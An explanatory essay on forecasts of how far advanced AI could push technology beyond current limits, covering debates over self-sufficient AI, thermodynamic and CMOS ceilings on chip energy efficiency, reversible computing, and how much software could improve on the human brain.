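# How Far Advanced AI Could Exceed Current Technological Limits

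## What does it mean to exceed current technological limits?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on chips in data centres. How capable they can be depends largely on the number of chips, their energy efficiency and the quality of the software. Forecasters draw on physics, biology, economics and engineering to estimate how much each of these could increase, and what AI systems could then build that people cannot build today. Their estimates range from modest improvements on current technology to machines that exist only in science fiction.

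Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, holds one of the bolder views. She expects a vast population of superhuman AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) to invent technologies far faster than people could. She thinks that a year or two into this process, they would probably have near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology (machinery that builds things by putting molecules in chosen positions). Denain and Ho (2026) quote this claim and examine it critically in *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, an essay for the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI.

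Cotra's claim combines two predictions. The first is that once AI systems do all AI research themselves, they will improve fast enough to leave human experts far behind. Denain and Ho find this quite plausible, or at least see no bottleneck that is clearly strong enough to prevent it. The second is that enough AI systems this capable could produce a starship or a nanoscale factory in a couple of years. That is true only if a shortage of very able workers is the main thing holding technology back, and Denain and Ho are much less sure that it is. Some technologies are harder to develop than others no matter who does the work, as a nuclear weapon is harder than an axe. Hardly anyone has estimated how hard nanotechnology would be, so Denain and Ho want researchers to study such technologies one at a time.

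Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, rejects the opposite extreme, that real-world data and social factors limit progress so tightly that better-than-human intelligence would add very little. He expects a messy mixture of the two extremes that varies by task and field.

Cotra has since put the two halves on a common scale. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she separates AI research from AI production, by which she means the whole chain of chip factories, equipment makers and power plants that produces and runs AI systems. For each she asks what would happen if all the people left:

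- At "adequacy", the work would go on at some pace, however slow. In every major sector of the economy so far, it would stop.
- At "parity", losing the AI systems would slow the work more than losing the people.
- At "supremacy", the work would speed up without the people, as happens in chess, where a human partner is dead weight to a computer.

In 2026 she judged that AI research was close to adequacy, and guessed that parity would come a couple of years after adequacy and supremacy a year after that. She expects supremacy in AI production to come later, and thinks it would bring supremacy in nearly any physical project whose result an outsider could check, such as sending something into space. Most of the uncertainty about spacecraft and nanotechnology concerns the period between supremacy in research and supremacy in production, when AI systems already outdo people at research but still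 need them to run the mines and factories.

### Four kinds of limit

People use the word "limit" for at least four things in this debate, and they often talk past each other as a result.

Physical law is the strictest limit on technology. No spacecraft can reach the speed of light, however capable its builders are. Physics does allow speeds close to it, so Cotra's wording ("near-light-speed") is consistent with this limit.

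A known engineering design has its own limits, usually well short of what physics allows. Nearly all current chips use a transistor technology called CMOS, which engineers have refined for decades and will eventually have little room to improve. Forethought's research note *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that the current type of chip could become about 200 times more energy efficient, while conventional computing as a whole could improve by a factor of a few million before reaching physical limits. Engineers who reach the limit of one design can look for another, but they may not find one soon.

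Present infrastructure means the factories, power stations, machines and trained people that exist now. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes chips for the leading AI developers and, in Cotra's view, is not expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects. Doubling its output would require more plants and more people who know how to run them, but no new physics or new kind of transistor. Infrastructure can still be a serious obstacle. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra in the magazine *Asterisk*, the technology writer Timothy B. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because so much of the knowledge is in the heads of people who tend one particular machine. Cotra replies that AI systems could train on those jobs beforehand,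 since automating them would be profitable, or could become good enough learners to work them out by trial and error.

The task itself can also set a limit. Two players of noughts and crosses who make no mistakes always draw, so a child who has mastered the game plays it as well as any machine could. More chips or a new theory of physics would not change this.

In Cotra's claim, exceeding current technological limits means getting past the limits of present infrastructure and known designs, but not those set by physical law or the nature of the task. Her January 2026 post in Planned Obsolescence describes how this might happen, in roughly the following order. AI systems without human help might first make their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same hardware. When those savings ran out, they would have to mine quartz, make chips and build power plants. To keep growing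 after that, they would need new energy sources and raw materials, and therefore new science. Cotra suggests that the hardware might end up as microscopic machines, something like bacteria, that copy themselves within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. Growth would continue until it approached hard physical limits.

### Bounds from above and below

Here, a ceiling is the highest value a quantity could reach under stated constraints, and headroom is the ratio of that ceiling to today's value. An estimate of either is of little use unless it states the constraints. For example, the ceiling on chip energy efficiency is much higher if any physically possible chip is allowed than if the chip must use CMOS.

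A technology's ceiling cannot lie beyond what physical law allows, but it may lie far below that. For example, physical law forbids a ship from exceeding the speed of light, but people may still be unable to build the engine, fuel supply and shield needed to reach even half that speed.

Existence proofs bound a ceiling from below. An existence proof is something already in the world, such as a brain or a bacterium, which shows that a performance is physically possible. Fruit fly populations can double in days, so a physical system that copies itself can double in days, and the ceiling on doubling speed is at least that high. Writing E for the best performance anyone has observed and P for the value that physical law forbids anything to exceed, the whole of the argument so far is

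E ≤ ceiling ≤ P.

An example is only as useful as its similarity to the thing under discussion. Denain and Ho accept the fruit fly as proof that physical things can double very fast, but they call it weak evidence about AI because anyone who dislikes the comparison can answer with a different one. Flies also feed on material that other organisms have made and produce only more flies, whereas an automated industry would have to make steel, glass and chips as well as copies of itself. Applying the fly's doubling time to factories therefore requires a separate argument.

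Neither bound can be used to predict when a technology will arrive. Throughout history, people could see from birds that heavier-than-air flight was possible, but nobody could have worked out from them when the aeroplane would arrive. Lee makes the related point that aeroplanes outdo birds in some respects, yet engineers are nowhere close to building a machine that has a bird's energy efficiency and can land on a branch. He suspects that the human hand, with its fine sense of touch and ability to heal, may be similarly hard for robot builders to match.

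The bounds show which values the evidence leaves open, but not how likely each one is, so a value in the middle of the range does not necessarily have even odds of being reached. Forethought warns that progress could slow long before it reached physical limits, whether through diminishing returns, regulation or something else. Its estimates leave out human constraints because physical limits are easier to analyse.

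### Height, speed and likelihood

How high a ceiling is, how fast anyone could approach it and how likely that is are separate questions, and evidence on one may be of almost no help in answering the others. Cotra and Lee, for example, debate the same end point, which they call self-sufficient AI: AI systems with enough robots, mines, chip plants and power stations to go on making more of themselves if every human died.

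Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years and a 10 to 20% chance of never happening, with a median of fifty years. Very little of their disagreement is about physics. Lee says that smart enough AI systems would probably figure something out, and his case rests mostly on how slowly physical products spread. Six years before the debate, he visited Starship, whose small wheeled robots were already delivering lunches on a university campus, and wrote that such robots seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere, even though Lee can't name a major technical breakthrough they needed. He estimates that going from a good humanoid prototype to a hundred million cheap, repairable robots would take ten to twenty years. Cotra thinks humanoid robots lack good brains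 more than good bodies, and she expects the brains to improve quickly.

Estimates of speed also depend on their starting point. Cotra's "year or two" begins when a large population of superhuman AI agents arrives. In an early 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, she said she expected AI to beat the best human experts at any job done remotely by computer in the early 2030s, and to control enough machinery to make more of itself a year or a couple of years later. Her dates may have changed since then. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time* (2026), she reported in March that AI systems were already starting to meet predictions she had made in January.

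Other forecasters agree that AI would greatly speed up technological progress but expect a slower pace than she does. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI that can do the work of human researchers would produce a century of technological progress in a decade. That would be extraordinary by any past standard, but it might still not produce a starship.

### Orders of magnitude and effective compute

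Headroom in AI can be large enough that forecasters measure it in orders of magnitude. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, two are a factor of a hundred, and twelve are a factor of a trillion. When quantities multiply, their orders of magnitude add.

Forecasters count computing work this way more often than anything else. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on floating-point numbers, a format computers use to store numbers that may be very large or very small. Forethought estimates that today's chips perform roughly 10¹³ FLOP per joule of energy. If a data centre's chips draw 100 megawatts for ten million seconds, a little under four months, they use 10¹⁵ joules and, at that efficiency, perform 10²⁸ FLOP.

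A raw count of operations doesn't account for improvements in software. Programmers keep finding ways to train equally capable AI systems with less computing, so forecasters use a measure called effective compute, which is the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If a new training method needs a tenth of the operations to reach the same performance, 10²⁸ FLOP with the new method are equivalent to 10²⁹ FLOP with the old one.

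Effective compute can therefore grow in three ways, which Forethought calls software, chip technology and chip production:

effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per joule × joules that the chips use

Take the data centre above, and suppose that over some years all three factors improve by amounts chosen only for illustration.

| Factor | Improvement | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
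| Software efficiency | 10 times | 1.00 |
| FLOP per joule | 3 times | 0.48 |
| Quantity of chips, by the energy they use | 5 times | 0.70 |
| All three together | 150 times | 2.18 |

The chips now perform 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP in the same four months, and with the better software this counts as 1.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP of effective compute. No single improvement was larger than tenfold. Actual progress has been similar. *The Next Decades Will Plausibly Be Completely Insane*, an essay that collects growth figures for AI, reports that software efficiency tripled each year from 2012 to 2023. Combined with growth in computing, this raised the effective compute used in the main phase of training more than tenfold a year, according to the essay.

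The long-run totals are so large because these factors multiply. Forethought estimates around 23 orders of magnitude with energy captured on Earth, in a note whose methods it describes as rough. An error in any factor carries through to the product, so the total is no more reliable than the weakest estimate behind it. Software is probably the hardest of the three to estimate, since a method that saves a lot of computing on one task may save little on another. Effective compute also measures input, so having 150 times as much of it does not make a system 150 times better at chemistry, and may not make it any better at a simple game like noughts and crosses.

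### AI in late 2026

So far AI systems have advanced furthest in work that needs only a computer. Anthropic reported that its models wrote 80% of its new code in May 2026, and in September OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous open problem in the mathematics of fluids; Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?* describes both. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects much faster gains within a year or two as AI systems begin to automate AI research. Progress in physical work is well behind. When Cotra and Lee held their debate, manufacturers were making thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but Cotra, the more optimistic of the two about robots, said these machines were not yet very useful.

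## How close are today's chips to the limits of physics?

Physics limits the energy efficiency of chips more directly than the other two factors that multiply into effective compute. A data centre with a fixed power supply can do more computing only if its chips do more operations per joule. The estimate that CMOS chips could become 200 times more efficient comes from a model of their transistors and wires, while the estimate that conventional computing as a whole could improve by a factor of a few million comes from thermodynamics.

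### The cost of erasing a bit

The thermodynamic ceiling rests on a result about erasing information that Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, published in 1961. Take a memory cell that holds a 0 or a 1 with equal probability, and reset it to 0 whatever it held before. The least heat this can produce follows in three steps:

1. The entropy of a system with W equally likely states is k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The cell had two possible states and now has one, so its entropy has fallen by k ln 2.
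2. Total entropy never falls, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2.
3. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy Q/T when they absorb heat Q. So Q/T ≥ k ln 2, and therefore Q ≥ kT ln 2.

At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this comes to 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One joule is therefore enough for at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures. Cooling the chip reduces the energy needed for each erasure but doesn't save energy overall, because the refrigerator that pumps the heat into a warm room uses at least as much energy as the cooling saves.

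The limit applies only to operations that lose information. Lloyd recounts in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that John von Neumann wrongly guessed in the 1950s that every logical operation must dissipate kT ln 2 of energy. NOT, which turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0, can in principle dissipate none, because the input can be worked out from the output. AND gives a 1 only when both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs, and the information about which pair it was is lost.

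### A ceiling for CMOS

Switching a CMOS gate takes between 10⁻¹⁶ and 10⁻¹³ joules, at least 35,000 times Landauer's limit. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) asked how much of this gap engineers could close without leaving CMOS. They define CMOS chips as digital chips that represent information as electric charge, keep memory and logic apart, and dissipate the energy of nearly every switch. This definition excludes optical wiring, carbon nanotubes and chips that compute inside their memory. They assume 4-bit numbers, which take less energy to process than longer ones and can be used for AI training, so their upper limit on efficiency is optimistic.

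They attribute the energy use to the transistors that switch, the wires between them, and the current that leaks through transistors that are off.

For transistors, the loss is the energy per switch times the number of switches per operation. A transistor that stored only kT ln 2 would flip at random, and reliable storage takes ten to a hundred times more energy. Ho and colleagues estimate the number of switches from a published circuit that multiplies two 4-bit whole numbers. It has 16 AND gates and 12 small adding circuits, or about 300 transistors. Perhaps a tenth of them switch at any one time, which gives 30 switches. The upper estimate of 3,000 allows for ten times as many transistors, to control the calculation, and assumes that they all switch. The tenfold allowance seems fair, because by their rough count NVIDIA's H100, the leading AI chip when they wrote, has about ten times as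 many transistors per 16-bit operation as a bare multiplier needs.

A wire stores a little charge whenever its voltage rises, and the chip loses energy each time it fills and empties that store. Per operation, the loss is

energy lost in wires = C × L × N × V²

where C is the capacitance of a metre of wire (the charge it stores per volt), L the average length of a wire, N the number of wires charged and V the supply voltage. Capacitance per metre has hardly changed since 2007, and Ho and colleagues allow for a tenfold improvement at most. Voltage has the most leverage because it enters as a square. Chips now run at about 0.7 volts, and theory permits 0.036. At that voltage, though, a transistor that is on would carry only about four times the current of one that is off, and correcting the resulting errors would probably cancel the saving.

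| Quantity | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 10⁻¹⁸ J |
| Transistors switched per operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| Wires charged per operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| Capacitance per metre of wire | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ F | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F |
| Average wire length | 12.5 nm | 190 nm |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 V | 0.6 V |

For wires alone, Ho and colleagues give a range of 1.5 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations per joule. The formula produces that range if the voltage is mistakenly left unsquared. With the voltage squared, the range is 2.4 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁹. The error doesn't appear to affect their final estimate, since squaring the voltage leads to roughly the same figure.

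Leakage matters very little. In the early 2000s the industry expected it to become the largest loss, and a chip the size of the H100 built with one older kind of transistor would leak about 520 watts, most of the H100's 700-watt rating. With newer transistors, in which the channel stands up like a fin, the whole chip would leak about a hundredth of a watt, so Ho and colleagues leave leakage out of the final sum.

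They then add the losses in transistors and wires and take the reciprocal to get operations per joule. They repeat this many times with values drawn at random from the ranges in the table, treating every order of magnitude within a range as equally likely. The geometric mean of the results is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five in either direction.

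Ho and colleagues use the H100's speed for 16-bit numbers, so they need a conversion to compare it with this limit. The number of steps in long multiplication grows with the square of the number of digits, so multiplying numbers four times as long takes 16 times as many steps. Dividing by 16 gives a ceiling of 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule. The H100 does 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule, so the ceiling is about 207 times higher. Their summary of the work gives a range of 50 to 1,000 times.

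The central figure probably overstates how efficient CMOS can become, because it counts only the wires inside the arithmetic unit. Fetching one bit from a chip's external memory now takes about 5 × 10⁻¹² joules. At the CMOS ceiling, an operation would take 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules, so a chip that fetched one bit for every 20,000 operations would use about as much energy on memory as on arithmetic. Designers would therefore have to improve memory nearly as much as logic. The efficiency of AI chips has doubled roughly every 2.7 years. At that rate, a 200-fold gain would take about two decades, or less if AI systems speed up chip design.

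### Three years later

Chips have improved since 2023, though how much depends on the number format. NVIDIA gives specifications for a 100-megawatt site that holds 40,000 of its new Rubin chips. Dividing the site's speed by its power gives 1.6 × 10¹² operations per joule with 16-bit numbers, 7 × 10¹² with 8-bit numbers and 1.4 × 10¹³ with 4-bit numbers. (NVIDIA also advertises a higher 4-bit speed, which relies on skipping zeros.)

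The 16-bit figure is only slightly higher than the H100's, but it counts the power used by the whole site, including cooling and networking, whereas Ho and colleagues counted only the chip's power. If each chip draws roughly 1.8 kilowatts, as 3DTested's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* reports, Rubin does about 2.2 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule. That is 1.6 times as many as the H100, a very small part of a 200-fold headroom.

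Going from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers makes Rubin a little over four times faster, as the square rule predicts, but going from 8 bits to 4 only doubles its speed. The CMOS ceiling is therefore about 340 times Rubin's speed for 4-bit numbers, compared with about 180 times for 16-bit numbers. Either the rule overstates the gain for very short numbers or NVIDIA has not yet built the best possible 4-bit chip.

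### Forethought's looser bound

Forethought then drops the assumption that chips use CMOS and assumes only that they erase bits. An operation on 8-bit numbers takes in two numbers and puts out one, so it erases at least 8 bits. Forethought rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. Landauer's limit permits about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule, or 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Today's chips perform about 10¹³ operations per joule, which leaves room for improvement by a factor of three million, or 6.5 orders of magnitude.

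Ten erasures is a reasonable minimum. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, an online essay, estimates fewer than 16 for an 8-bit multiplication, assuming that the machine loses both inputs completely. Ordinary circuits lose far more. In the 4-bit multiplier that Ho and colleagues used, each of the 8 input bits goes to four AND gates, so the gates take in 32 bits. The product has only 8 bits, so the circuit discards 24, plus 4 more if it rounds the answer to 4 bits. Forethought's reasoning would have given about 5 erasures for 4-bit numbers.

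The same layout for 8-bit numbers discards about 120 bits. If discarding each bit uses kT ln 2 of energy, the maximum falls to 2.5 × 10¹⁸ operations per joule, and the room for improvement shrinks by an order of magnitude. A different circuit could avoid some of this loss, for instance by using one copy of a bit to clear another, but that would be a step towards reversible computing.

Forethought also mixes number formats. Its Landauer-based ceiling is for 8-bit numbers, the 200-fold headroom it quotes for CMOS comes from 16-bit numbers, and its figure for today's chips has no stated format. This could matter because comparing the H100's 16-bit efficiency with the 8-bit ceiling would give a gap of 7.3 orders of magnitude instead of 6.5. The table below treats each format separately. It uses NVIDIA's figures for a whole site, converts the CMOS ceiling by the square rule, and assumes 5, 10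 and 20 erasures for 4-, 8- and 16-bit numbers.

| Format | Today, per joule | CMOS ceiling | Headroom | Landauer-based ceiling | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 1.4 × 10¹³ | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 340 | 6 × 10¹⁹ | 4 million |
| 8-bit | 7 × 10¹² | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 170 | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 4 million |
| 16-bit | 1.6 × 10¹² | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 180 | 1.5 × 10¹⁹ | 9 million |

Mixing formats had little effect on the estimate. With matched formats, the total headroom is between 6.6 and 7 orders of magnitude. The number of erasures per operation is a much larger source of uncertainty.

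### One gigawatt at three efficiencies

Suppose a data centre draws one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and computes with 8-bit numbers. With present technology it would hold 400,000 Rubin chips. The table shows how fast it could run at each level of efficiency, and how long a training run of 10²⁹ operations would take if every chip worked at full speed throughout.

| Efficiency | Operations per second | Time for 10²⁹ operations |
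|---|---|---|
| Today | 7 × 10²¹ | 165 days |
| CMOS ceiling | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 23 hours |
| Landauer-based ceiling | 3 × 10²⁸ | 3 seconds |

Computing that takes a gigawatt today would take about 6 megawatts at the CMOS ceiling. At the Landauer-based ceiling, it would take about 230 watts with 10 erasures per operation, or nearly 3 kilowatts with 120. Nobody has a design for a machine that could reach the Landauer-based ceiling. It would have to move data using almost no energy and erase each bit with 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, while still working reliably at speed.

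### Computing without erasing

A computer that erased nothing could in principle exceed both ceilings. It would need logic gates whose outputs determine their inputs. One example is the Toffoli gate, which has three inputs and three outputs. It passes the first two bits through unchanged and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it becomes the AND of the first two, and because the gate also outputs those two bits, it loses no information.

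A computer that keeps every intermediate result soon fills its memory. Works in Progress describes a solution that Charles Bennett, another IBM physicist, published in 1973. His computer runs the program and keeps every intermediate result, copies the answer elsewhere, and then runs the program backwards until the memory is as it was at the start. It can undo a sum such as 3 + 5 because it still has the 3 and the 5, whereas an ordinary computer usually keeps only the 8.

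This takes extra memory and steps. *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing* (Thumann and Soloveichik, 2026) works out the best compromise for a long chain of steps on a machine that can store only a few checkpoints, which are saved copies of its complete state. With 8 checkpoints, the machine can run up to 128 steps and clear away its intermediate states without erasing anything. A ninth checkpoint doubles the maximum length of the chain but nearly triples the number of moves, because the machine has to recompute states it had already cleared away.

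Erasing now and then often uses less energy. Suppose a machine has room for four checkpoints and an erasure uses eight times as much energy as a reversible move. The best schedule then makes nine reversible moves and one erasure for every four steps of progress, which uses 17 units of energy. Erasing after every step would use 36, so the eightfold difference between an erasure and a reversible move saves only about half the energy. Once an erasure uses less energy than a reversible move, the machine should erase after every step.

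Most of the energy in a real chip is in the charge on its transistors and wires, and reversible logic is useful mainly because it lets the chip recover that charge. *RENESIS* (2026), which presents a tool for making ordinary circuits reversible, points out that charge can flow back to the supply only if the circuit un-computes the state it was in. The chip must also raise and lower its voltages gradually (adiabatic switching), which makes it slow. Halving the speed roughly halves the energy per operation, so the chip draws about a quarter of the power. FirstPrinciples explains that two such chips do the work of one full-speed chip on half the electricity.

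Whether this is worth doing depends on the price of chips. When Ho and colleagues wrote, an H100 sold for $30,000 and used about $3,000 of electricity over five years. Buying a second one to halve the electricity bill would have cost $30,000 and saved $1,500. A second chip would be easier to justify if chips became much cheaper, or if a data centre could not get more power at any price. Converting a CMOS circuit to reversible logic is also likely to increase the chip area, according to *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026).

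In August 2025, Ice River, a prototype chip from the London company Vaire, used about 30% less energy than an ordinary chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Michael Frank, a Vaire scientist who has worked on reversible logic since the 1990s, says it is the first chip to combine such logic with an on-board power supply that recovers the energy. The device is simple, though. Vaire's Hannah Earley told eeNews Europe that the team had put most of its effort into the power supply and limited the logic to shift registers and adders.

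In April 2026, Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* still described the company's silicon as a proof of concept. Vaire says it believes all computation will be reversible in 15 years. Erik DeBenedictis, who runs another computing company, told Science News that Vaire was much closer to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it, but still had a challenge ahead. Ice River shows that energy recovery works on a chip, but its 30% saving is about 0.15 orders of magnitude, and it is not yet known whether energy recovery could ever reach a factor of a hundred, let alone a million.

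### The one-kilogram computer

Reversible computers avoid Landauer's limit, but quantum mechanics still limits their speed. *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, by Margolus and Levitin, shows that a system with average energy E takes at least πħ/2E seconds to change from one state to another that is completely distinguishable from it. Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Flipping a bit is a change of this kind, so the system can perform at most 2E/πħ simple operations per second. E is the energy the computer contains, and the computer need not use any of it up.

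Lloyd applied the bound to a kilogram of matter occupying one litre. Its energy, given by E = mc², is 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which allows 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. A single Rubin chip does about 1.75 × 10¹⁶ eight-bit operations per second. That is about 34 orders of magnitude fewer, although each eight-bit operation involves many of the simple operations Lloyd counted.

To run at this speed, the computer would have to use all the energy in its mass, at a temperature of roughly a billion kelvin, with complete control over the state of every particle. In a real computer, nearly all of that energy remains in the mass of the atoms, and each bit uses billions of electrons because the redundancy makes chips reliable and possible to manufacture. The bound also depends heavily on the assumptions. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* finds that gravity tightens it by three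 orders of magnitude for parallel computing and by nine for serial computing. A computer that stored its bits in atomic nuclei, which the same paper describes as more realistic, could perform about 10³⁹ serial operations per second. Even that is more than twenty orders of magnitude beyond a present chip, so a forecast for this century could be very wrong and still fall far below it.

### Is the brain near the limit?

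The brain runs on about 20 watts, according to the American standards institute NIST, and people often cite this as proof that computing can be far more efficient than it is today. In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that AI could kill everyone, claimed that the brain is about a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit allows. Jacob Cannell, who has written at length on the efficiency of brains and chips, replied that the brain is close to the limit. If Cannell is right, an AI system that redesigned its own hardware would have much less to gain, which would remove some of the support for Yudkowsky's picture of a sudden leap in ability.

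*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* answers Cannell point by point, and Cannell responds in the comments. He argues that a reliable bit needs about 1 electronvolt (1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules), roughly 50 times Landauer's limit. The essay objects that a machine can recover most of this energy when it erases the bit. Cannell agrees for reversible machines, but says that brains and ordinary chips lose all of it. He also estimates that the equivalent of an 8-bit multiplication takes about 6,000 electronvolts, because synapses add up many small, noisy signals. The essay puts a digital multiplication below 0.32 electronvolts and says a computer has no apparent need to copy the synapse.

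Most of the argument was about wires. Cannell modelled a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which copies its bit from the last and gives off heat in doing so. Energy use would then grow with distance, however good the engineering. The essay replies that moving a bit does not erase it. A hard disk drifting through space, for example, carries its data any distance without using energy. Steven Byrnes objected to the tile model itself. He pointed out that when the voltage at one end of a short wire rises, the rest of the wire rises with it almost at once, so its parts never hold different bits and no information is lost.

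Another commenter, spxtr, offered a 100-metre coaxial cable as a counterexample to Cannell's claimed minimum of about 10 femtojoules per bit per millimetre (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules). From the cable's published signal loss and a standard formula for the capacity of a noisy channel, spxtr calculated that it could carry a bit using about 0.05 femtojoules per millimetre. This counts against a minimum meant to hold for any wire, but it does not show that chip wiring could do as well, because the cable is far too thick for a chip and the calculation assumes a perfect receiver.

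*Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reports the result of a small prize contest on the question, which ended in July 2023. The organiser, who described himself as a layman, had been sympathetic enough to Cannell's view to give a talk on it. By the end of the contest he was much more sceptical and thought the tile model was probably invalid. Ege Erdil, who wrote the CMOS estimate with two co-authors, was among the winners. Cannell had already agreed that he should speak of limits for "conventional computation".

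With that qualification, his numbers are more plausible. The CMOS ceiling of Ho and colleagues, converted to 8-bit numbers, is about 5,300 electronvolts per operation, close to Cannell's 6,000 for the brain. They derived it from the capacitance and voltage of metal wires, without using tiles. Cannell may therefore be about right on how efficient a machine can be if it throws away the energy of every signal, as brains and present chips do, but such a machine would still use nearly 20,000 times more energy than thermodynamics requires.

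## How much more could better software get from the same hardware?

Better software can raise effective compute without more chips or power. The limit on software gains is harder to estimate than the limit on chips, because no law of physics gives the minimum computation needed to learn a subject like chemistry. Forecasters start from the human brain because people can learn chemistry, so the amount of computation their brains use to do it must be enough.

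### How much computing a brain does

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, looked for a number of FLOP per second that would be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does, given the right software. He consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods:

- The mechanistic method counts the operations it would take to model the brain's own workings in enough detail to reproduce what it can do. For illustration, suppose a brain has 10¹⁴ synapses (connections between nerve cells), each passes on one signal a second, and modelling a signal takes ten operations. The total is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.
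- The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job computers can already do roughly, such as the retina, and scales up to the whole.
- The limit method starts from energy. At Landauer's limit, the brain's 20 watts would pay for about 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures a second. If a computer needs no more operations than the brain erases bits, that number is an upper bound.
- The communication method uses the amount of information that passes between parts of the brain. Carlsmith discusses it only briefly.

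Carlsmith finds a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second plausible for matching the human brain, mostly because of the mechanistic method. He gives the functional method less weight, partly because the retina may be unlike the rest of the brain. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed below 10%. He is a philosopher by training, calls these back-of-the-envelope figures, and warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have favored low estimates.

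Carlsmith's figure is an estimate of how much computing would be enough to match the brain, and the minimum needed could be lower. The most efficient way to do a task need not resemble the brain's way. A pocket calculator, for example, does long division efficiently without working like a brain.

If he is right, hardware is already plentiful. With 8-bit numbers, a single Rubin chip can do about 17 times as many operations per second as his central figure for the brain, and the one-gigawatt data centre from the last section could do enough for seven million brains. Memory could still be a problem. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich, who would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of its synapses. He didn't have that much memory, so he had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

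### From one lifetime to twelve orders of magnitude

Training a system takes far more computing than using it once. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, a program that classifies images. It uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP on each picture, but its training took about 10¹⁹, a billion times as many. A brain learns while it runs, so the computing behind an adult's knowledge can't exceed everything the brain has done up to then. In round numbers an adult has lived a billion seconds, or 32 years:

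10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

Forethought compares this figure for a human lifetime with the training of GPT-6, which in March 2025 was a hypothetical successor to OpenAI's GPT-4. It assumes that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would be as large as that from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which gives 10²⁹ FLOP of training. If each of the model's operations were as useful as one of the brain's, the model would have used 100,000 times as much computing as a person to learn a comparable amount. Making the software as efficient as the brain would therefore be a gain of 5 orders of magnitude.

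The brain may itself be well short of the best possible learner. Forethought uses an estimate from Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, which adds another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude based on both the data people learn from and the brain's algorithms.

The argument about data is that the brain is severely undertrained, meaning it gets very little experience for its size. A developer with a fixed amount of computing can train a large network briefly or a smaller one for longer, and the brain looks like a very large network trained briefly. People also spend little of their lives on focused study. A pupil who studies four hours a day, 200 days a year, for 16 years studies for 46 million seconds, about 5% of the billion seconds. Cutting the rest would save a factor of about 20, or 1.3 orders of magnitude. The real saving is probably smaller,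 because people learn to see, move and talk in the other 95%. Better teaching material could save more.

Evolution searched blindly for the brain's design and may easily have missed designs with better algorithms. A brain also has to grow from a single cell, fit inside a skull and run on 20 watts, and software is free of those constraints. People differ widely in ability although their brains are much alike, so the typical brain can't be the best of its kind. Copies of a program can also exchange what they have learned directly, whereas people can pass on what they know only through language.

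The sum then ranges from 5 + 4 = 9 to 5 + 10 = 15, with a midpoint of 12. The existence proof covers only the first 5. The other 7 at the midpoint are a judgement about how much better than a brain a learner could be, and no such learner exists to study.

Davidson and Houlden got this part of the estimate by asking various people how software could improve on the brain and by how much, then having others review the answers. They describe it as especially speculative. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. One critic objected that a forecast of how big one could be offered no evidence, even informal, about the limits that determine its size. The reply to a similar criticism conceded that the uncertainty was much larger than the range in their simulations, which would allow for both more and less dramatic outcomes.

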